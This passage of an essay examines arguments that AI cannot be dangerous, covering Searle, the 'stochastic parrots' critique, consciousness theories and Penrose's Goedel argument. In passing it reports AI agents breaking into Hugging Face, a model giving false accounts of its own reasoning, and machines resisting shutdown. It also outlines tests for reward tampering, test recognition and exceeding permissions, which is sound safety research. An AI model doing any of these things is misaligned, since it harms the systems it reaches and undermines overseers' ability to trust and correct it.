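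Russell made the same point in his reply to Brooks, which MIRI quotes. His main concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness". By quality he meant how well the expected results satisfy the objective people gave the machine. A decision can be excellent by this measure but terrible for the people affected, as when the hospital program bought 100 beds and no nurses.

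Hibbard wrote that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI is in its behaviour. Computers that drive cars can hurt people without feeling any hatred, and he noted that Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe.

Hibbard is right about the danger but slightly unfair to one of the passages he quotes, in which Searle wrote that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour "is irrelevant". Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and for that purpose he may be correct, since a machine that only imitates a brain from outside might not be an artificial brain. But this standard is no use for deciding whether a machine is safe to be around.

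### Guilt and responsibility

Searle's conclusion about danger doesn't follow, but some of what he said is still important. If computers have no real motives, they can't be malicious, and it makes no sense to blame or punish them. We may still ask why their owners ignored signs of danger, as we might ask the owner of a rotten tree that fell.

This matters because companies may find it convenient to blame the machine. In 2024 Air Canada in effect told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. Searle's view supports the tribunal, because if the chatbot has no mind, the responsibility must lie with people.

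In The Hedgehog Review (2014), Ned O'Gorman, a scholar of communication, worried about a related mistake. He accepted that computers have no psychological reality but was not very reassured, because people already behave as though computers believe and desire things. Someone who thinks a program cares about them may trust it too much. This is a good reason to be careful with words such as "wants", which AI safety research uses constantly.

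### Stochastic parrots

Searle accepted that a machine without understanding could pass any test. Other critics also say that machines lack understanding, but they predict that machines will therefore fail in situations unlike those in their training data. If these critics are right, such machines may never be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Experiments can test their prediction because it is about what machines can do.

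In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one islander. Its small talk is convincing. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be no help, because it knows only which words go together.

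In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance). They meant that a model strings words together according to how probable the combinations are, without reference to meaning. Their paper mainly warned about the harms of large models, including their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from text, and about readers who see meaning in fluent nonsense. The four later criticised talk of powerful digital minds as a distraction from such harms.

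Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which shows that a system trained largely on text can do much more than the octopus story led many readers to expect. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's view of meaning, because the models were trained on far more than two islanders' messages, including a great deal of text about bears, and many were also trained on images and people's ratings.

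Researchers have also looked inside the models. In "Emergent World Representations" (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it anything about the board or the rules. They trained a second program to work out what was on each square from the network's internal activity alone. This program was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the internal activity to match a different position, the network usually predicted moves that were legal in that position, so it had built something like a picture of the board and was using it to predict moves.

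In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found similar steps in one of its commercial language models. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity representing Texas appeared inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had evidently identified the state before naming the capital. They also found that the model added numbers by one method but, when asked how it had done so, described the method taught in school. Such false explanations are a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by asking it questions.

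Other experiments support the critics. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it produced valid routes almost every time. But when they reconstructed the map that its routes implied, they found streets that could not exist. Closing 1% of the streets, which forced the network to find detours, cut its success rate to 67%. In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets accurately but had not learned Newton's law of gravity. When they had it predict the forces involved, its predictions implied a nonsensical law.

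The critics' word "parrot" is therefore too broad. Some networks build internal models and use them to reach answers, while others get good results from a patchwork that fails when conditions change. The same system may do both. These experiments concern understanding in the behavioural sense, which comes in degrees and varies from task to task. They can't show whether a network understands anything in the inner sense, and Searle would say that a picture of an Othello board inside a computer is just more symbols.

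METR's 2026 results fit this mixed picture, since the models did well on long tasks that a computer can check but badly at designing new tests. It is reasonable to argue that poor understanding still limits what these systems can do, but much harder to argue that it keeps them harmless, because agents understood enough, in the behavioural sense, to break into Hugging Face.

Poor understanding can also make a system more dangerous. The taxi network looked excellent until someone closed a few streets, and a customer who had seen only its normal results would have trusted it. A power company that relied on a similar network to run the grid might not discover this weakness until a storm disrupted the grid.

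## Consciousness must be solved first: Rufin VanRullen's test of the claim, 2025 to 2026

Searle thought that a machine without consciousness, or subjective experience, couldn't have real motives and so couldn't turn against people by itself. Some people make the broader claim that AI can't be dangerous until it is conscious, and others say that nobody can make AI safe until science has explained consciousness.

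### Who makes these claims

In 2021 a reader named Eugene Norman told the blogger Scott Alexander that AI designed for narrow tasks would never lead to superintelligence. "There's no becoming self aware in the algorithms," he wrote. Unlike Searle, who argues that a machine without consciousness lacks motives, Norman argues that it lacks ability.

Alexander replied in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that he had no idea what self-awareness was, but computers without it already beat people at chess, Go and *StarCraft*. He expected them to do whatever else Norman thought required self-awareness. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. Alexander wrote that a submarine could still attack you with nuclear weapons even if you proved from its blueprints that nothing in it swims.

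Bengio has also heard people argue that AGI is impossible or centuries away because "AIs will never be conscious". He answers that this conflates consciousness with AGI, since it isn't clear that AGI requires consciousness.

Some critics think the people worried about AI are the ones who rely on consciousness. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), AGI advocates assert that artificial consciousness is so obviously imminent that people must deal with the risk of extinction now. If that were the usual argument, doubts about conscious machines would badly weaken it. But in *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and the most common argument for existential risk doesn't mention consciousness. Twelve speakers made this argument, which is that a vastly more capable system with the wrong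 goals would push people aside. Another argument, made by four speakers, starts from the premise that a superintelligence need not be conscious.

It is harder to find anyone who says outright that safety research must wait for a theory of consciousness. Jennifer Prendki, a physicist who moved into AI, comes close. Brain Inspired's *BI 217 Jennifer Prendki* introduces her as someone who thinks it would be useful to understand life and consciousness before trying to build AGI. In the transcript from The Transmitter (2025), she says that AI "freaks me out" and that her worry starts with how little many AI researchers understand about consciousness. The host, Paul Middlebrooks, points out that no one understands it. Prendki's advice is a reason to delay AGI, but safety researchers could continue their work in the meantime.

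The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science made a similar appeal in a 2023 open letter, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*, which called consciousness research essential "to ensure AI safety". Bengio signed it, and so did the neuroscientist Anil Seth, as he writes in *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad, Bad Idea* in Nautilus. The signatories wanted more research on consciousness, but they didn't ask anyone to stop working on safety until that research was finished.

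The OmniSentient Collective Podcast's *AI Alignment & Consciousness* raises the question of whether alignment and the "hard problem" of consciousness (explaining why there is any experience at all) could be the same problem. On this strict version of the claim, nobody could solve one without solving the other.

### Two separate axes

The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen examines the link between consciousness and danger in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, first released in November 2025 and revised in May 2026. VanRullen (2025) uses the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to what we have been calling capability. He uses "consciousness" to mean only how experience feels. He excludes a system's ability to use or report information about itself, because a chatbot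 that calls itself "I" already has that ability.

VanRullen then draws a graph with intelligence on one axis and consciousness on the other. A newborn baby can feel hunger and pain but can do very little about either. Deep Blue played chess at a superhuman level but, according to Durham University's *ChatGPT can't think* (2023), had no feelings or experiences. VanRullen argues that existential risk rises with intelligence and, to a first approximation, doesn't depend on consciousness. He thinks people expect AI to become conscious as it gets cleverer because cleverer animals seem to have richer inner lives.

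VanRullen places current AI fairly low on both axes. A person knows the word "chocolate" from seeing, smelling and tasting it, while a language model knows it mainly from the words that appear around it. He assumes that experience requires such connections to the senses and to action, and admits this is unproven. His low score for intelligence is easier to dispute, since AI agents have broken into a company's computers, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

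VanRullen imagines a method that makes an AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. Using it on a weak system would create a conscious being about as clever as a cockroach, a mouse or perhaps a parrot. That being might deserve our sympathy, but it's hard to see how it could threaten humanity. VanRullen concludes that consciousness by itself adds no existential risk.

VanRullen's conscious mouse shows that consciousness isn't enough to make a system dangerous. This counts against films in which a computer becomes dangerous as soon as it becomes conscious, but it doesn't refute Norman, who thinks that a system can't be dangerous without consciousness. To refute him, we need an example of a system that is dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

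### Russell's program

Stuart Russell gives such an example in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that VanRullen quotes. Someone hands you a program and asks whether it threatens humanity. You analyse the code and find that running it will destroy the human race. Then you learn that the program will also be conscious when it runs. Russell says this changes your prediction "not at all."

The same is true if you learn that the program will *not* be conscious. You predicted its behavior from its instructions, which haven't changed. The hospital program that bought 100 beds and no nurses would have done so whether or not it was conscious.

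Engineers haven't found computers departing from their instructions in ways that no fault or random error could explain. They would find such cases if, as someone could object, consciousness made computers act differently from their code.

A better objection is that nobody can analyse a large neural network the way Russell imagines. Learning that such a network was conscious might therefore help us predict its behaviour, just as learning that a stranger is a nurse helps us predict how they will act in an emergency. This would help only if conscious systems tended to behave differently from others, or could do things that others can't. VanRullen considers both possibilities.

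### Why theories disagree about machines

Most theories that allow for conscious machines are forms of computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. On other theories, consciousness requires something no program can supply.

| Theory | What consciousness requires | Could software on an ordinary computer be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | A physical structure whose parts affect one another as a unified whole | No |
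| Biological naturalism | Being alive | No |
| Global workspace theory | Broadcasting selected information to all of the system's specialised parts | Possibly |
| Higher-order theory | Representing one's own mental states | Possibly |
| Attention schema theory | Having an internal model of one's own attention | Possibly |

The main disagreement is whether consciousness is more like chess, where a simulated game is a real game, or more like digestion, where a simulated stomach digests nothing. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the hardware is physically connected, so a conventional chip won't become conscious whatever program it runs. Seth defends a form of biological naturalism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He thinks consciousness may belong only to living systems, though not necessarily to all of them, and that life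 need not be based on carbon.

Nobody is close to settling this. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, the neuroscientist Hoel (2026) counts hundreds of theories of consciousness and finds no consensus. Some researchers have combined many theories into a single probability that an AI system is conscious, but he reports that the result can range from 1% to 80% depending on their assumptions.

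We don't need to know whether AI is conscious to judge whether it is dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face felt nothing if integrated information theory is right, and may have felt something if one of the functional theories is right, but Hugging Face had the same security problem either way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that today's language models are conscious. VanRullen remarks that if Hinton is right, extinction can't be a direct and immediate result of AI consciousness, because humans still exist.

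Norman could still be right if the most dangerous capabilities require consciousness and computers can't be conscious. AI progress would then stop before it reached those capabilities. But someone who gives each claim a 50% chance, and treats them as independent, should give only a 25% chance to both being true, which leaves a 75% chance that AI faces no such limit. If the limit does exist, researchers will discover it by measuring what AI systems can do, which they already try to do.

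### Would a conscious machine be kinder?

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who developed attention schema theory, thinks AI will be much safer if it is conscious. In a 2017 paper that VanRullen quotes, he argues that consciousness is the root of empathy, because people understand one another by attributing consciousness to others. He writes that computers without this ability are "sociopaths" and that giving them consciousness is "of the utmost priority". The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have made a similar argument, and VanRullen knows of at least two companies that aim to make AI safer by making it conscious.

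This may be true, since someone who knows what pain feels like has a reason to spare others from it. But sociopaths are conscious too, so Graziano's comparison shows that consciousness doesn't guarantee kindness. VanRullen accepts that empathy may also require other things, such as a body like ours, and that conscious humans have so far created most of the threats to their own existence.

Consciousness could also make AI harder to control. Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike* includes the argument that conscious systems would have interests beyond those people give them. For example, a system that enjoys its existence would have its own reason to avoid being switched off.

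Hoel therefore recommends the reverse of Graziano's plan. He wants engineers to build AI that wouldn't be conscious under any plausible theory. One of his models is a lookup table, which stores an answer for every possible input and so has almost no inner workings for a theory to apply to. He argues that a system with good reason to believe it wasn't conscious would have no selfish reason to resist being shut down.

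But Russell's coffee robot resisted shutdown only so that it could fetch the coffee, and it would have had the same reason even if it knew that it felt nothing. Hoel's proposal might stop an AI system from demanding rights or putting its own welfare above ours, but he accepts that other alignment problems would remain.

To test Graziano's idea, researchers could build two equally capable systems, only one of which has an internal model of its own attention, the feature his theory links to consciousness. The idea would gain support if the system with this feature harmed people less often, even with no sign that anyone was watching, and became more harmful when researchers removed the feature. Researchers would also need a third system, trained to predict people's feelings but lacking the feature. If it behaved just as well, consciousness would not be needed to explain the result. Even a clear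 success would show only that the feature makes AI safer, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything.

### Does capability require consciousness?

The other possibility is that AI needs consciousness to reach the highest levels of capability. VanRullen calls this "conscious supremacy", a term he adapts from the researcher Ken Mogi. Mogi modelled it on "quantum supremacy", the point at which a quantum computer does something ordinary computers can't do in practice. Scientists have proposed that consciousness helps people form concepts, monitor their own thinking and reason deliberately. If a machine can't do these things without consciousness, making today's models larger will eventually stop making them more capable. Companies racing to build AGI would then have to make their systems conscious, perhaps without realising it. The most dangerous systems would all be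 conscious, but the danger would still come from what they can do.

Animals provide some support for this, since the most intelligent species also seem to be the most conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls this evidence partly circular, because we judge which animals are conscious partly by how intelligent they seem. Even if the link is real, evolution may have produced both in the same animals by accident.

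Research on unconscious processing in people suggests the opposite. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they can't see an object, but can still point to it or guess its shape much better than chance. The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness* uses this condition, known as blindsight, as evidence that information can guide behaviour without conscious experience. But these patients' vision is much worse than other people's, and they usually have to be persuaded to guess, so conscious sight may still have advantages. Alternatively, the injury may simply have destroyed both the experience and part of the ability.

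Conscious supremacy would become more plausible if AI systems kept failing at tasks that people can do only consciously, and improved only after engineers added a feature that some theory links to consciousness. Ordinary explanations would also have to be ruled out. For example, METR found in 2026 that models were poor at designing new tests, which fits the idea, but the models may just have had too little practice. The idea becomes less plausible each time a system without such a feature masters a task that seemed to require conscious thought.

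VanRullen notes that there would be no existential risk if only conscious machines could become very capable and all conscious machines were kind. He calls this "probably wishful thinking". He also concludes that research on AI consciousness can go ahead without fear of raising existential risk. He has a stake in that conclusion, because he develops AI systems based on global workspace theory. The conclusion is also a little too strong, since he accepts that such research might unlock dangerous capabilities.

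### Can AI systems suffer?

Consciousness is central to another question, whether people can wrong an AI system. If a system can suffer, it matters how people treat it, even if it is too weak to harm anyone. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) treats the mistreatment of AI systems as a separate danger from unaligned AI, and argues that developers should avoid both.

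VanRullen names two possible mistakes about AI consciousness after films. The first is named after *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. People who wrongly believe that a chatbot is conscious may withdraw from human company, or even hurt someone for the chatbot's sake. The second is named after *I, Robot*, in which people treat robots as mere tools. Treating conscious robots this way could cause suffering on a huge scale, and a capable system that people mistreat may also become dangerous. Preventing one mistake makes the other more likely, because companies can't sensibly both reassure users that a chatbot feels nothing and urge them to consider its feelings.

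Butlin and Lappas (2025) argue in *Principles for responsible AI consciousness research* that the organisations training the largest models are the most likely to build conscious systems, even if they don't intend to.

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes asking instead about valence, meaning whether a system's states are good or bad for it. Valence may be easier to investigate, and it is more closely related to suffering. A system that experienced the colour blue but never felt anything as pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but couldn't suffer.

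AI safety can conflict with AI welfare. To keep AI safe, researchers switch systems off, erase their memories and deceive them in tests. We would hesitate to do these things to a being that could feel them. Consciousness could therefore affect which safety methods are acceptable, even if it makes no difference to how dangerous a system is.

### Safety research without a theory of experience

The best argument for solving consciousness first is that people who want AI to prevent suffering and protect happiness may need to know what these are and who can have them. The forum post *AI safety and consciousness research* develops this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. A superintelligence without experience might similarly know every physical fact about pain and joy but never have felt either. It might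 not realise that it was missing anything, and might conclude that people's talk of feelings was meaningless.

This is a good reason to study consciousness, but not to put off safety research. A system without conscious experience could still ask people what hurts them. The post also includes the reply that a system may give excellent answers to ethical questions and not act on them, so developers would still have to learn how to control it.

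The post also argues that physics can't guarantee how a conscious machine will behave because it can't yet explain consciousness. But engineers can rarely guarantee how a complicated system will behave, and they can still make it safer. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without an agreed theory of consciousness, even though these drugs are meant to remove it. They made anaesthesia much safer by measuring doses, breathing and blood pressure. A theory might still help with the few patients who wake up during surgery.

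AI safety researchers can do the same with many of their problems:

- **Reward tampering.** This means taking control of the mechanism that gives the reward. Researchers can give a system access to the file that records its score, and count how often it changes the file instead of doing the task.
- **Recognising tests.** Researchers can compare how often a system breaks a rule when there are signs of a test and when they have removed as many of those signs as they can.
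- **Exceeding permission.** They can give an agent access to one computer on a simulated network and record whether it tries to enter the others.
- **Resisting shutdown.** They can tell a system to stop halfway through a task and count how often it carries on.

Suppose a system keeps running in 30 of 1,000 shutdown tests. Its developers change the training, and in 1,000 new tests it keeps running 3 times. They still have to check that it hasn't merely learned to recognise the tests, but they can do both the tests and this check without knowing whether the system feels anything when they switch it off.

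## Understanding needs quantum physics: Roger Penrose's argument

Roger Penrose thinks that no computer will ever understand anything, because human understanding depends on physical processes that a computer can't imitate. He is a mathematical physicist at Oxford and shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes. Searle reached a similar conclusion with his Chinese room, but Penrose starts from a mathematical theorem. He set out the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and strengthened it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994):

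1. Whatever fixed set of rules mathematicians trust, they can see the truth of a statement that those rules can't prove.
2. Therefore, mathematical understanding is not computation.
3. The brain produces this understanding, so it must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.
4. Therefore, no computer will ever understand.

In Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, Penrose says he rejects the idea of computers taking over the world because it is "unreal", not because he dislikes it. In a 2024 conversation, which FQxI posted in November 2026 as the video *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he discusses why he still believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* sums up the usual opinion of his theory as "almost certainly wrong, but Penrose is brilliant".

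### What Gödel proved

The logician Kurt Gödel published the theorem in 1931. It is about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions, or axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough that a computer can check every step. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be about proofs. For any system that includes basic arithmetic, he could then construct a statement, G, which amounts to "This system cannot prove G."

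G is the statement that the system can't prove G. Suppose the system does prove G. Then it can also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which means that G is true.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable statement of its own.

In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) recalls learning Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953. Until then he had more or less believed that minds are computers, and had worried that Gödel had found truths beyond human reason. He was delighted to conclude instead that people can go beyond any set of rules they have reason to trust.

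### From the theorem to the mind

Penrose asks us to suppose that a single program captures every method of proof available to human mathematicians. Mathematicians trust their methods, so they should believe that the program proves only true statements and is therefore consistent. But then they can see that the program's G is true, even though the program can't prove it. So they have a method that the program lacks, which contradicts the assumption that it captures them all.

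Penrose applies the argument only to statements that a particular calculation never ends. One example is the statement that a computer search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would go on forever. This is either true or false, whatever one's philosophy of mathematics.

The standard reply is that mathematicians using Gödel's reasoning have proved only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional statement too. To do better than the system, mathematicians must also know that it is consistent. They may have good reason to believe this about a short list of axioms, but a program that captured all of human mathematical thought might be far too long for anyone to check. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960.

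An expert can miss a contradiction in even a short list of axioms. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a system meant as a foundation for arithmetic. Nine years later, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

Turing had answered the argument before Penrose made it. In 1950 he replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits Gödel's theorem places on machines. He had also said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent. The theorem applies only to systems that never contradict themselves, so if people and machines both make mistakes, it doesn't show that people can do anything machines can't.

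McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, also appealed to human error, citing Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Penrose answers that such errors are correctable, and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can see in principle. If mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, he adds, all of science would collapse. But his critics need only say that nobody can be certain about a program too complicated to survey, not that mathematical reasoning is unsound. Passengers can likewise reasonably trust an aircraft without being able to prove that it will never crash.

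In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) found a different problem in a second argument from *Shadows* that most critics had missed. In that argument, a mathematician considers the hypothesis "I am this program" and works out what follows. Chalmers objected that any reasoner certain of its own soundness falls into contradiction, whether or not it is a computer, so the fault would lie in the certainty. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner makes claims only about whether calculations end. He imagined a being that accepts such a claim exactly when it is true, and can trust itself consistently. This is a good answer to the charge that self-trust is always contradictory, but it doesn't show that mathematicians resemble this being, which by Penrose's own account is not a computer.

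### A program nobody can check

Penrose's most careful conclusion is that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. He notes that none of the nine critics disputed this. But this conclusion is compatible with a brain that runs an algorithm that is slightly unsound, or one that is sound but that no one can know is sound. Step 2 of his argument needs to rule out both.

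He therefore asks where an unknowable algorithm could have come from. Evolution is unlikely to have selected one for advanced mathematics, because our remote ancestors didn't do any. He thinks it selected a general, non-computational ability to understand. But evolution could equally have selected a general, computational ability to learn and reason, and people could later have used it for mathematics, just as they play the piano with hands that evolved for gripping.

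Penrose considers whether engineers could build such an algorithm instead. He accepts that they might use neural networks and produce something almost unimaginably complicated. But he argues that they would still know the methods they had used, so they could work out the corresponding formal system and its G.

Developers of modern AI know how they trained a model, and could in principle write the whole process down as one program. But they don't know that everything the model asserts is true, and usually they know that some of it is false. Penrose finds it implausible that no procedure could weed out the errors from a finite list of the machine's claims. Such a procedure may well exist, but to apply Gödel's theorem in the way he wants, someone would also have to know that it had caught every error.

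### Why "quantum" is not enough

Even if step 2 is true, Penrose needs physics that no computer can simulate, and ordinary quantum physics doesn't qualify. A quantum computer is faster than an ordinary one at some tasks, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute given enough time and memory. An ordinary computer can simulate 50 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by keeping track of 2⁵⁰ numbers, about a quadrillion. For 300 qubits it would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the method is hopeless in practice. But Gödel's theorem applies even to machines with unlimited time and memory, so this practical limit doesn't help Penrose. The theorem also applies to quantum computers.

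Penrose wants a change in quantum theory at least as great as the one Einstein made to Newton's theory of gravity. The argument that AI can't match the brain because the brain is a quantum computer leaves out this change, which is the part that matters to Penrose. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. Penrose suggests that a superposition becomes unstable when its states differ enough in their gravity, and that it then settles into one of them. He hopes that no computer could calculate which one. He admits that his reasons for expecting this are far from conclusive and that the theory "has yet to be discovered".

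### Microtubules

Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, proposed that this happens in microtubules. These are hollow cylinders, 24 millionths of a millimetre wide, that help cells keep their shape. They are made of tubulin, a protein that can take different shapes. In the proposal, tubulin molecules in many microtubules enter a shared superposition of shapes. When the superposition collapses, the outcome changes the strength of connections between neurons, and so affects what a person thinks and does.

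The superposition has to last long enough to matter. It ends early if its different states affect anything in the surroundings differently, a process called decoherence. For example, if a tiny grain in water were in two places a centimetre apart, the first collision with a water molecule would destroy the superposition for all practical purposes. Physicists often cool quantum devices close to absolute zero to prevent decoherence, but the brain is warm and wet.

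Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly quantum superpositions in the brain would end. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell. Collisions and electrical forces would end this superposition in 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. For microtubules, he got 10⁻¹³ seconds. Brain processes take about 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, which is at least ten billion times longer than either superposition would last.

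Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed about neurons but replied that Tegmark had modelled the wrong thing in microtubules. He had considered a moving kink of electric charge in two places at once, whereas their theory concerns the shape of tubulin. His formula for the survival time is roughly

τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

Here *a* is the distance to the nearest ion outside, *m* is that ion's mass, *T* is the temperature, *N* is the number of charges in the superposition, *q* is the size of each charge, *s* is the distance between the superposed positions, and ε₀ and *k* are physical constants. Tegmark took *s* to be at least the width of a microtubule, but in Hameroff and Penrose's theory it is about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller. Since *s* is in the denominator, this change alone lengthens the time to about 10⁻⁶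 seconds. With other corrections, Hagan and colleagues calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and up to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if ordered water around the microtubules protects them.

They also objected that Tegmark's formula gives longer times at higher temperatures, the reverse of what physicists observe. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a separate 2004 calculation, found a mistake in their own treatment of temperature.

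Tegmark's figure therefore does not refute the theory as its supporters describe it. But to reach the timescale of thought, they rely on a protective effect of water that they suggested but did not measure. Even with that effect, they estimate that a superposition of a billion tubulin molecules would survive for a tenth of a second at most, while it would need half a second to collapse through gravity. A larger superposition would collapse sooner, but the brain would have to protect more molecules at once.

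### Experiments on the theory

In 2024 Mike Wiest and colleagues at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then an anaesthetic gas. The rats took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them the right way up. This result supports Hameroff, who has long argued that anaesthetics work by acting on microtubules. But the study used few rats, and microtubules also transport material inside neurons, so the drug could have delayed unconsciousness without any quantum effect. Wiest's group didn't measure a superposition, let alone an uncomputable one. Decisive Liberty's newsletter *Quantum Proof Your Soul Isn't Code* nevertheless uses the experiment to promote the claim that more computing power will never make a machine conscious.

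Another group reported the same year that microtubules in the laboratory glow more efficiently under ultraviolet light than separate tubulin molecules do. This fits a quantum effect called superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together. The finding is evidence that some quantum effects survive in large protein structures at room temperature. But this kind of glow lasts only billionths of a second, and the experiment did not study thought.

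Physicists have also tested the idea that gravity causes collapse. In the simplest version, collapsing particles should give off faint radiation. A detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy found too little radiation for that version to be correct, and the team ruled it out in 2020. Penrose's own version doesn't have to produce this radiation, so the result doesn't rule it out.

All three experiments concern step 3. Even if someone conclusively proved that superpositions in the brain are long-lasting, Penrose would still have no evidence that their collapse is uncomputable.

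### The test in mathematics

Searle allowed that a machine without understanding might behave perfectly. Penrose made the bolder claim that a computer without genuine understanding would usually be "found out, when subjected to sensitive enough questioning". In *Shadows*, he invented a dialogue with a robot that is better at mathematics than any person, in order to show that computing could never produce such a robot.

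FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The differences between the two sets can't explain such a large change.

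The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, so unsolved problems are a better test, but they also leave more room for mistaken claims. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had only found existing papers with the solutions. In 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used other people's ideas without proper citation.

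On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that almost every result came from one AI agent and one prompt.

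About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest, and they have only begun. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, found seven relevant, and saw that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

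One of the best-known results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) was "pretty sure" it was a proof because it had passed the Lean check, but wrote that almost no human had yet understood any of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, thought the paper presenting the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

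Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* and Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* describe the state of other famous claims after OpenAI announced more results on 26 October:

| Claim | What others can check, or have checked |
|---|---|
| A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about equations for flowing fluids | A Cambridge team found that the Lean proof differs from the proof in the paper, but the team's leader thinks the Lean version does solve the problem |
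| The Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in a small space, holds in every dimension | OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version, and independent review is still to come |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems, is false | OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version, and three specialists will lead the review |
| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it |

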